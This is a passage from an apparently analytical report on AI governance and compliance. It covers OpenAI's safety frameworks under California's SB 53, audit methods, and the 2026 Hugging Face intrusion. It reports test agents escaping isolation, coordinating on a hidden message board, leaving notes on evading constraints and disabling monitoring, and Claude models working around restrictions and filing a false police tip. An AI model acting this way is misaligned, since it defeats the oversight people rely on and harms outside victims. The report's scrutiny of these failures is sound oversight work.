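The EU code helps explain OpenAI's tiers. As METR quotes it, the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as Critical for cybersecurity, which on the published wording corresponds to Tier 3, the highest. Unless OpenAI's full European framework contains a fourth tier, the company needs to write one to meet the code's requirement. OpenAI has published no tiers for harmful manipulation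 and calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

### September 2026: three releases without tiers

A dispute over the newer framework arose within four months. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The claim concerned the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of their system cards assigned a risk tier or had a section matching any of the four categories. OpenAI had instead published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework.

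OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had asked the state in August to add rules to SB 53, so it was not opposing the law itself.

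Forlini describes the framework as committing OpenAI to give each new model a tier in all four categories, but the text is less strict. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it could not assign a tier for harmful manipulation because it has not defined any. A later sentence, about deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, omits that qualification: "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI also promises to record the results in the transparency report that California requires, and to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches.

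OpenAI does not expressly promise in the framework to publish a model's tier, so it could argue that it reviewed the tiers internally and published the substance under the older labels. For hacking, this is a fair defence and the missing label would be little more than poor record-keeping, because anyone who knows that Astra is Critical can work out that it meets the description of Tier 3.

The defence is much weaker for loss of control, because no older label corresponds to it. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results in the transparency report. If OpenAI assessed loss of control and published no results, the report was probably incomplete. If it made no assessment, it did not follow its framework. Its best answer would be that the system cards cover the subject under another heading. The GPT-5.3-Codex card did something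 similar in February, when its section on sandbagging included tests for deception and sabotage run by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. An auditor would look for similar passages in the three later cards and ask whether they amount to a risk assessment or only report a few test scores.

### Auditing a framework clause by clause

An internal auditor would break these disputes into smaller questions, starting with whether every promise in the framework has its own row in the obligation register. This takes care, because companies often write promises as descriptions. In one sentence of the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that it manages access tightly, monitors its environments continuously and has independent assessors check that its controls work. The register needs a row for each of these three promises, and each is also a statement of fact that would become false if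 the practice stopped.

Some rows will contain no testable commitment. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, so it would comply whether or not it did. The auditor marks such rows as untestable but keeps them in the list, so that the board can see how much of the framework commits the company to anything.

The auditor writes a yes-or-no question for each remaining promise, such as "Did the Safety Advisory Group approve a misalignment report before large-scale internal use began?" If the company has defined "large-scale", auditors can answer this without the long argument that "Were the misalignment safeguards adequate?" would cause. Two auditors with the same documents should reach the same answer. If they can't, either the question needs rewriting or the promise is unclear, which is itself a finding.

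The auditor then specifies what evidence would answer the question, preferably before seeing any of it. Records made at the time of the decision are the strongest evidence, because a justification the company wrote after a journalist called shows what it thinks now, but not whether it considered the matter before the release.

A developer makes few major releases, so the auditor should examine all of them. The auditor should also examine at least one minor update and one model that only staff use, since those are easier to overlook. For controls that run every day, the auditor should test a random sample. OpenAI, for example, lists approval by several people among its protections for unreleased model weights. If one access request in ten lacked a second approval, a random sample of 10 requests would miss the problem about 35 per cent of the time, and a sample of 25 about 7 per cent.

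Five grades are enough: met, met late, not met, not triggered and cannot tell. "Not triggered" needs evidence too, or auditors could use it to avoid judging awkward promises. In an internal audit, "cannot tell" should count against the company, because without the record it cannot prove that it complied. When an outsider gives the same grade, it means only that the company has not published enough to decide.

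The table applies the method to four of OpenAI's promises, using public evidence.

| Promise | Yes-or-no test | Evidence needed | What outsiders cannot see | Grade on public evidence | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyber (Preparedness Framework) | Did the advisory group approve a misalignment report for GPT-5.3-Codex before that use began? | The report, the group's decision, staff access logs | When internal use began and how large it was; any unpublished report | Apparently not met on the plain reading; not triggered on OpenAI's | Restrict internal use until the report is complete; rewrite the clause |
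| Review the tiers in each risk category before accepting the remaining risk (Frontier Governance Framework) | For each of the three releases, does a record from before deployment show this review? | Papers for the advisory group, approvals with dates and times | The entire internal record | Cannot tell | Add a field for each tier to the approval form and block approval if one is blank |
| Publish details of risk assessments at launch (same) | Did OpenAI publish results for every category it assessed? | System cards, dated copies of web pages, internal assessments for comparison | Assessments that OpenAI made but left out | Partly met, if Forlini's account is right | Publish an addendum for each release; change the system card template |
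| Assess the framework at least every 12 months from the law's effective date (same) | Did OpenAI complete a California assessment by 31 December 2026? | Signed assessment, list of the changes it considered | Nearly everything, since OpenAI does not promise to publish it | Not yet due | If late, complete it within 30 days and tell the board why |

OpenAI's promise in the first row concerned internal use of the model, which may have begun weeks before the public release. If it began in December 2025, it began before SB 53 took effect, although it presumably continued afterwards. Outsiders cannot determine the start date, but anyone with the access logs could do so in minutes.

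The Midas Project could spot the missing tiers because anyone can check what has been published, but it could not tell whether the advisory group had reviewed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this limit in 2025, arguing that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Internal auditors can see the unpublished evidence, but how much their conclusions should be trusted depends on who they are and whom they report to.

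A corrective action needs more detail than a table can hold. For the missing tiers, the head of safety systems might be responsible for the fix and have 30 days to change the approval form and the system card template. The auditor would then check the next two releases and close the finding if both have tiers supported by a dated assessment. If the tiers appear but nobody can produce the assessment, the finding would stay open because only the paperwork had changed.

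In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to track and appropriately investigate any reported or "otherwise identified" potential breach of the policy, and to take corrective action where a report proves true. A detailed allegation in a national business magazine surely qualifies, so it should have started this process. The auditor should therefore ask for the investigation file on GPT-5.3-Codex, including who decided that the safeguards did not apply and whether that person had also worked on the release.

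The auditor would also look for commitments that no watchdog has raised. The April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that is Critical for cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards for that level, which it had not done when it published the text. The auditor should ask for the version of the policy in force when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, and for the dated standard that allowed work to continue.

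### When a promise proves unclear

OpenAI knew its framework was ambiguous before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, since it described the problem in the system card published the same day. It chose to release the model, explain what it had meant and promise clearer wording in future versions. That was more candid than staying silent, but it let the company decide what its own promise meant when one of the two meanings was inconvenient. The company had three better options.

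The safest option was to follow the stricter reading. The disputed clause covers large-scale internal use, so OpenAI could have limited the number of its own staff using the model while it wrote the misalignment report. The clause would still have allowed customers to get the model on 5 February, although OpenAI would then have been in the odd position of restricting its own engineers more than its customers. Work inside the company would also have been slower for some weeks.

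Delay makes sense when a short wait would produce the missing evidence. If a reliable test of long-range autonomy had been a month away, OpenAI could have waited and then shown that the model fell below the threshold. In February OpenAI had no such test and gave no date for one, so an open-ended delay would have been hard to justify to anyone in the company who thought the strict reading was a drafting error.

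If the strict reading was an error, OpenAI should have amended the framework and published its reasons before the release. If it had used the 30 days that SB 53 allows for publication, the old promise would still have been on its website at the release, which was Larkfield's problem. Publishing first lets critics object before the decision is final. OpenAI would also have had to explain why a model that can hack, but perhaps cannot work alone for long, is safe to use widely without these safeguards. The system card contains parts of a reasonable case for this.

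The people who discover an ambiguity in the framework are usually working towards a launch date, so it helps to have a default rule for resolving it. The company could follow the stricter reading unless someone outside the release team approves an amendment, which the company then publishes on its website before releasing the model. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Whether they would treat a safety framework the same way is unknown, but a company that has followed the stricter reading would not depend on how a court resolved the ambiguity.

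OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rules on whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, and it supported the company's view that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without it, subject to review by a board committee. The group's support has some value because it shows that experts looked at the question, but they were not independent of the people who wanted the release.

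### How twelve developers' frameworks compare

Unclear promises are common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. The researchers, who work or worked at SaferAI, drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped these under four equally weighted headings and weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be.

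Each company received a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the headings and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. The other seven scored between 8 and 18 per cent, with Cohere last. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

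| Heading | Median | OpenAI | Anthropic | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 26% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 38% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 35% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 33% | 34% | 51% |

The totals are low partly because companies were scored against a standard that the researchers call aspirational. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is more informative, because at least one company has already published each practice that the ceiling counts. This gap is widest in governance, where AI companies least need to invent new practices. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit.

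Stelling and colleagues also found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". OpenAI's later framework has the same weakness. The company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but gives no probability or other measure that would let an auditor tell when a model exceeds them.

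The scores assess only companies' written commitments, so they cannot show whether a company followed them. The study also predates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and the third version of Anthropic's policy. It is useful to auditors mainly as a source of wording, since a company with a weak clause can look up which competitor has a stronger one.

### Do binding promises become vague ones?

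Critics of laws like SB 53 object that a company that writes its own promises and is penalised for breaking them will write promises it cannot break. Gallagher argues that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules", and two of her examples show why a company's lawyers might want weak rules.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but the conflict was easy to see. Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini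 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first said that its existing evaluations still applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. The Midas Project disputes this. A breach is much harder to prove when a commitment depends on a word like "material" than when it sets a numerical limit, so companies have a legal incentive to avoid numbers.

OpenAI's two frameworks fit the same pattern in one important respect. The voluntary Preparedness Framework attaches specific safeguards to a High cyber rating, including the one at issue in February. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, attaches none to any tier. Gallagher makes the same criticism of Anthropic's compliance framework. However, OpenAI's legal framework covers smaller disasters than the voluntary one and adds loss of control as a separate category.

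But the law may not be the main cause of vagueness. According to Stelling and colleagues, an earlier draft of xAI's framework had specific capability thresholds, which were dropped from the final version in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Companies can evidently soften their wording because of embarrassment or commercial pressure, without any threat of a penalty. Repealing the penalty would therefore not restore the precise promises, and it would make the remaining ones unenforceable.

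Some defenders of SB 53 regard its flexibility as a strength. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, for the view that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ziosi and colleagues also favour flexibility, provided governments can check the results, but a vague promise leaves them little to check. If a company promises "appropriate" testing, an official with full access to its records can confirm that testing took place but has no agreed standard for judging whether it was enough.

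Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, and proposes following the model of US accounting, where an independent board of specialists writes the rules under a federal regulator's oversight. Companies therefore do not write the rules that their auditors apply. She points out that audits would achieve little if they only checked companies against empty promises. This seems right, and it is the strongest objection to relying on outside audits alone. But accounting rules could draw on decades of practice, whereas OpenAI still cannot reliably measure long-range autonomy. A standards board for AI would have to leave some of the hardest questions open for years or set rules on them without knowing the answers.

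Existing law limits how vague a framework can be. Because OpenAI uses one public document for California and Europe, the EU's requirement for measurable tiers also affects what Californians can read. The September dispute also shows that hedged wording offers only limited protection. OpenAI wrote "where appropriate and practicable" into its framework, but within four months it faced a serious allegation based on unqualified sentences elsewhere in the document and on the act's rules for transparency reports.

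To check whether the company's framework is becoming vaguer, a board can ask the internal auditor to report each year how many of its promises are testable, how many the company has added or removed, and how many it has weakened. If the number of testable promises fell from 60 to 45 between two versions, the directors should ask why the company lost each of the 15, even if it had met all the remaining promises.

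## The Hugging Face intrusion: incident reports, investigations and repairs

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant the environment to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

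After the intrusion, officials began demanding the internal records that the Midas Project had been unable to see.

### The official response, July to November 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

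On 3 August, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve 11 classes of records and to protect staff who report wrongdoing (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also told it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it had such tests under control. They mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes without naming any. Such a letter cannot compel a company to act, but the attorneys general warned that a court could punish OpenAI for losing the records.

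Alabama, one of the 15 states, followed with a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. The state issued it on 20 August and gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer-protection law by failing to ensure the safety of its products, according to the Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). That law is hard to apply here because no consumer in Alabama bought the test. The state would presumably have to show that OpenAI misled its customers about how safely it works.

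California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena around the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). By then other incidents had come to light. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models, and that the Federal Trade Commission was said to be stepping up its own inquiry. Members of a Senate subcommittee also sent questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). On 2 November, Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that a subpoena had also come from Delaware,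 which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine aimed at conduct that endangers the community. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected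 organisations, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

Neither Boone nor Smalley lists SB 53 among the claims. The reason may be that SB 53 offers the Attorney General a financial penalty, whereas in this suit he is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would owe $200,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 episodes, and far more if it counted every misled customer. An order governing how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more to a company of its size than either sum.

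### Was it a critical safety incident?

Most of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly do not fit the public facts. OpenAI lost control of its models, but no public account mentions a death or an injury. Nothing public suggests harm on a catastrophic scale either. The act counts damage to intangible property towards its damage threshold, though not falls in share value, so the private code that the agents copied from Hugging Face might count, but no known loss comes close to the threshold.

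The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Its requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk looks the easiest part to meet, since the agents escaped OpenAI's control and around 700 of them took part in an unsupervised cyberattack, according to Not For Private Gain. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably does not help OpenAI much, because it prompted the models to find complex ways of breaking into a target, and so designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. The company could answer that a model asked to get past defences had got past more than anyone intended.

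Deception is the hardest element to establish. Agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an improvised board, and one left notes on escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. A court might call this covert coordination. But a team at OpenAI noticed the board as early as May without grasping its significance, which suggests that the agents had not hidden it very well. Escaping containment is also different from deceiving the people who oversee it. It is therefore defensible to conclude that the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, the view GovAI attributed to California officials.

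A later disclosure may fit the definition better. Boone reports that in October OpenAI said its internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were working inside the company rather than taking a test, so whether the disclosure meets the definition would depend on whether any of them used deception to do this.

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it reported the July intrusion to Cal OES. Outsiders cannot find out through a records request, because incident reports are exempt. If the state officials' reading is right, OpenAI had no duty to file a report.

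SB 53 could still apply through OpenAI's own framework. In the Frontier Governance Framework, published in late May, the company says it monitors its environments continuously. It later acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Not For Private Gain, that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI may have had other monitoring in place, and the sentence in its framework may refer to ordinary network security, so an auditor would want to check both possibilities.

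In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by having SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and testing for events such as break-ins, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. OpenAI had lobbied against the original bill. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of such safeguards could protect large developers from smaller rivals, but he thought the safeguards might still be necessary.

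### The agreement that let OpenAI restructure

Bonta's office already had unusual influence over OpenAI. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26 per cent of the business, worth some $130 billion, according to CalMatters. California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, which California recorded in a memorandum of understanding.

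Several of them concern safety:

- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only its mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards and halt a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board but may observe the company's board meetings.
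- The company gives the foundation the staff and resources it needs, publishes a yearly report on its mission, and meets the attorneys general regularly.

These promises belong in OpenAI's obligation register beside its statutory duties, because some have deadlines. For example, a second director had to be serving only on the foundation's board by late October 2026. OpenAI had not named one when Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September.

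That assessment is the fullest critical account of how the oversight has worked. Nine of the foundation's ten directors also sit on the company's board. The group found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time. It also lists the warnings before the attack. Agents had been using the message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The group concludes that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack.

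OpenAI's side comes mostly from testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, said it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, its requests for more data had caused other delays, and the company had not pushed back. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the intrusion. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation. The critics took his testimony as a sign that the directors do not see oversight as the foundation's job.

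Not For Private Gain opposed parts of the restructuring, and warnings look clearer in hindsight. The two delays are good evidence that the committee has some power. But the July models did their damage before any release, while OpenAI was still testing them. Whether the committee can stop a test depends on its contractual approval right over "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published the contract. The public also does not know whether anyone told the committee about the events of May and June.

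A written rule for stopping tests would be an easy repair. If a model under test gained unauthorised access to the internet, the company would have to stop the test and tell the committee's chair within a day, and only someone outside the testing team could approve a restart. The chair might well agree to restart the next morning, but there would be a record of who accepted the risk.

### Records that have to exist before the letter arrives

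The attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep 11 classes of records, which it can do only if those records exist. The table rearranges the classes and lists the record a developer would already need to have been making for each.

| What the attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep | Record that must already exist | How a company could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Material on the July intrusion, earlier intrusions and the use of exposed credentials | Full logs of what agents did, in tests as well as products | Automatic deletion; no logging in test environments |
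| How and when OpenAI became aware | Alert log showing who saw each alert and what they decided | Decisions made by voice or in disappearing messages |
| Material on the unreleased model | Register of model versions, with the safeguards switched on for each test | Overwriting an old version |
| Internal reviews and public statements | Drafts, approvals and the evidence behind each statement | Keeping only the final text |
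| Tests of advanced hacking, and the policies meant to make tests safe | Approved test plan and a signed check that the environment is isolated | Plans that exist only in an engineer's notebook |
| Notes that agents left for later versions, and the response | Copy of what the agents wrote, made before any clean-up | Rebuilding the system |
| Concerns and recommendations about safeguards | Log of each concern and the answer to it | Concerns raised only in conversation |
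| Staff who took part or knew | List of people on each test and what each could approve | Departures and reorganisations |

OpenAI appears to have lost some evidence in July, when its staff rebuilt the crashed service and wiped the message board as a side effect. No letter had arrived yet, and they were probably just trying to restore the service. Even so, Alabama requires OpenAI to explain any relevant document that no longer exists, including who destroyed it, when, how and why. Copying the board before the rebuild would have been much easier than answering those questions.

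Retention periods matter just as much. Suppose Larkfield deletes agent logs after 30 days and its models follow the same timetable as OpenAI's. When the letter arrives on 3 August, Larkfield has already deleted the logs from before 4 July, including those of the activity that worried staff on 27 June. If it kept logs for 90 days, they would go back to 5 May, a week before the agents began using the board.

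A company also needs to be able to suspend deletion quickly, using what lawyers call a legal hold. One instruction should cover agent logs, email, chat, code and the systems of outside contractors. Larkfield could test this twice a year by placing a hold on a small project and checking, after the normal deletion date, that nothing has been deleted. The hold should start when the company classifies an event as serious, because American courts generally expect a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be weeks before an official writes to it.

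The company should also name one person to answer regulators. By November OpenAI was dealing with subpoenas from at least three states and questions from the Senate and the EU's AI Office, and each could compare OpenAI's answers with those it had given the others. Alabama also wants an affidavit from whoever compiled the response, and few people would want to sign one for a search that six departments had carried out separately. The regulator lead should keep a log of every request, with its deadline, what the company sent, what it withheld and why. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI disputes that it failed to cooperate, and a company in that position could use such a log to prove its cooperation.

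In one of its requests, Alabama asks for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model test, with no date limit. Investigators need to find people who saw the warnings, but the request could do some harm because employees may hesitate to put concerns in writing if a state can obtain their names. A company that accepts anonymous concerns could still hand over the concerns and its responses, but it would have no names to disclose for some of them.

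### Anthropic's disclosures and the police tip

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. If that is right, the cases fall outside SB 53's definition of deception, and the law required no report unless somebody was hurt.

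Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the more serious, because OpenAI's models broke through a barrier and coordinated with one another, whereas Anthropic's models had been left with an open connection. The difference may not matter much to the victim.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, reported another group of cases. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police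 called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

That two-month delay includes the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to pass it on, and the repair depends on how long each took. If noticing the tip took nearly all of that time, faster legal review would have made little difference and the company needed better monitoring. If an engineer saw the tip in July, the company needed a rule about whom to tell. An incident record should therefore give separate dates for the event, its discovery and each notification.

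The state laws do little about slow detection because their deadlines run from discovery or from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company that takes two months to notice an incident but reports it two days later meets every deadline. SB 53 also does not generally require companies to tell victims. The false tip would not have qualified as an incident under SB 53, since it injured nobody and misled the police rather than Anthropic.

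Larkfield could fill that gap by adopting, as a voluntary rule, the criteria OpenAI used for its 100 notices, with a deadline of 72 hours from discovery. According to Duball, OpenAI notified outsiders when a model had bypassed their security controls, might have made an online service unavailable, or had otherwise harmed their websites or services. A false murder tip would probably meet the last criterion.

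### From the first alert to the retest

The two companies' experience suggests an order for repairs:

1. Detect the event. Monitoring has to cover tests as well as products, and no test should start until the monitor has caught a planted alert.
2. Classify it. Somebody outside the testing team decides within hours, from a written list, whether the test stops. A lawyer separately compares the facts with each legal definition.
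3. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the logs, and anything the agents wrote, before they patch or rebuild.
4. Report. Regulators, victims and the board committee all receive accounts drawn from one timeline.
5. Find the cause. The investigators ask why the model acted as it did and why nobody stopped it, as well as which weakness it used.
6. Correct it. Each repair has an owner and a deadline.
7. Retest. Somebody tries to make the failure happen again before work resumes.

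The most important part of the order is that the investigation comes before the repair. After OpenAI removed the message board in early July, the agents found another way to communicate within three days. The company had closed one route, but the tests were still running and the models were still looking for others. A proper investigation would also have examined why the June warning did not reach someone willing to stop the test.

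OpenAI's later repairs went further. It published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. It also paused a significant number of training and testing workloads for its next model, Astra, until they met a stricter security standard, and announced that it would update its Preparedness Framework. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI accepted both, so its repairs probably went beyond paperwork. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards for Astra, although its framework had promised to specify them in advance.

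OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and an auditor would ask what it had to pass first. Suppose Larkfield rebuilds its test environment and an independent team makes 20 attempts to get out, all of which fail. A barrier that fails one time in ten would still survive 20 attempts about 12 per cent of the time, and 50 attempts about 0.5 per cent of the time. Both figures make the barrier look stronger than it is, because they assume the attempts are independent, while a capable model learns from its failures and shares what it has learned. The retest should therefore include the model that escaped, or one at least as capable, with no live connection behind the barrier.

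### Reporting early, and what it can cost

If Larkfield discovers an intrusion that might not meet a legal definition, the best reason to report it early is that other people can still protect themselves by changing passwords or checking what an agent copied. Larkfield may also be unable to keep the intrusion secret. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its models were involved, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own part in the attack, and probably not for long.

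However, SB 53 gives no immunity to a company that reports an incident, and nothing in the act stops the Attorney General from using the report in a case against that company. California's lawsuit shows the danger, because Bonta's allegations draw on OpenAI's own account of more than 80 losses of control, its October disclosure about disabled monitoring, and a research report it published in November. A cautious lawyer could conclude that OpenAI should have said less.

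But Bonta also uses OpenAI's silence against it, alleging that the true extent of its violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency". If his account is accurate, OpenAI disclosed enough to alarm the state but too little to satisfy it, which may be worse than disclosing either more or less. Saying less at the start might have delayed the lawsuit, but OpenAI would still have received the subpoenas. Early reporting looks like the better choice when outsiders already know about an incident or when it leaves somebody exposed. The case is weaker for a harmless near miss that meets no definition of a reportable incident. A company might reasonably record such an event, repair the cause and mention it in its next published risk report.

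The first report should be short and state facts that will still be true in a month, such as "An agent reached an outside server at 10:00 and copied files." It should leave out legal conclusions such as "We lost control of the model because of inadequate safeguards," which nobody can support on the first day and which may be used against the company in court.

Legal privilege complicates the investigation that follows. American law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, as well as documents prepared because of expected litigation. It does not protect the underlying facts, so an engineer who is asked when an alert went off has to answer if she knows, even if she has also told a lawyer. A company that voluntarily gives a privileged report to one regulator usually loses the protection against everyone else. Courts also consider why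 a company commissioned a report. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One hand over a security firm's report on the bank's data breach, largely because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit.

Putting the whole investigation under privilege slows the repair and protects less than it appears to. The engineers fixing the test environment, the board committee and the internal auditor all need to read the findings, and some regulators will insist on a root-cause analysis. Each extra reader weakens the claim of privilege.

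Larkfield could instead keep two sets of documents from the first hour. Engineers would record the timeline, cause and repairs, assuming that a regulator will read them. Lawyers would write separately about which laws apply and how exposed the company is, and share that advice with as few people as possible. Withholding the lawyers' documents would take work. Alabama's instructions, for example, require OpenAI to list each document it withholds, with the author, recipients and reason, and to keep the original intact. A company that marks every email about an incident as privileged could have to list thousands of documents, and an official who finds that most of them are routine engineering notes will have good reason to doubt the company's other privilege claims.

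## The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers: retaliation law and manager training

On 9 October 2026, while several states were investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says it dismissed them for a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers deny this and fear that the dismissals will stop their former colleagues from speaking up. As of early December 2026, no court or agency appears to have ruled on the dispute.

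The two accounts could both be partly true, since an employee can raise a genuine safety concern and also mishandle a document. A compliance programme has to deal with both the concern and the mishandling, without using either as a pretext to ignore the other.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the information or the policies. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as calling the investigation "thorough".

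Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the intrusion. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers say he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

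The researchers made their case on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They wrote that communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI replied with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

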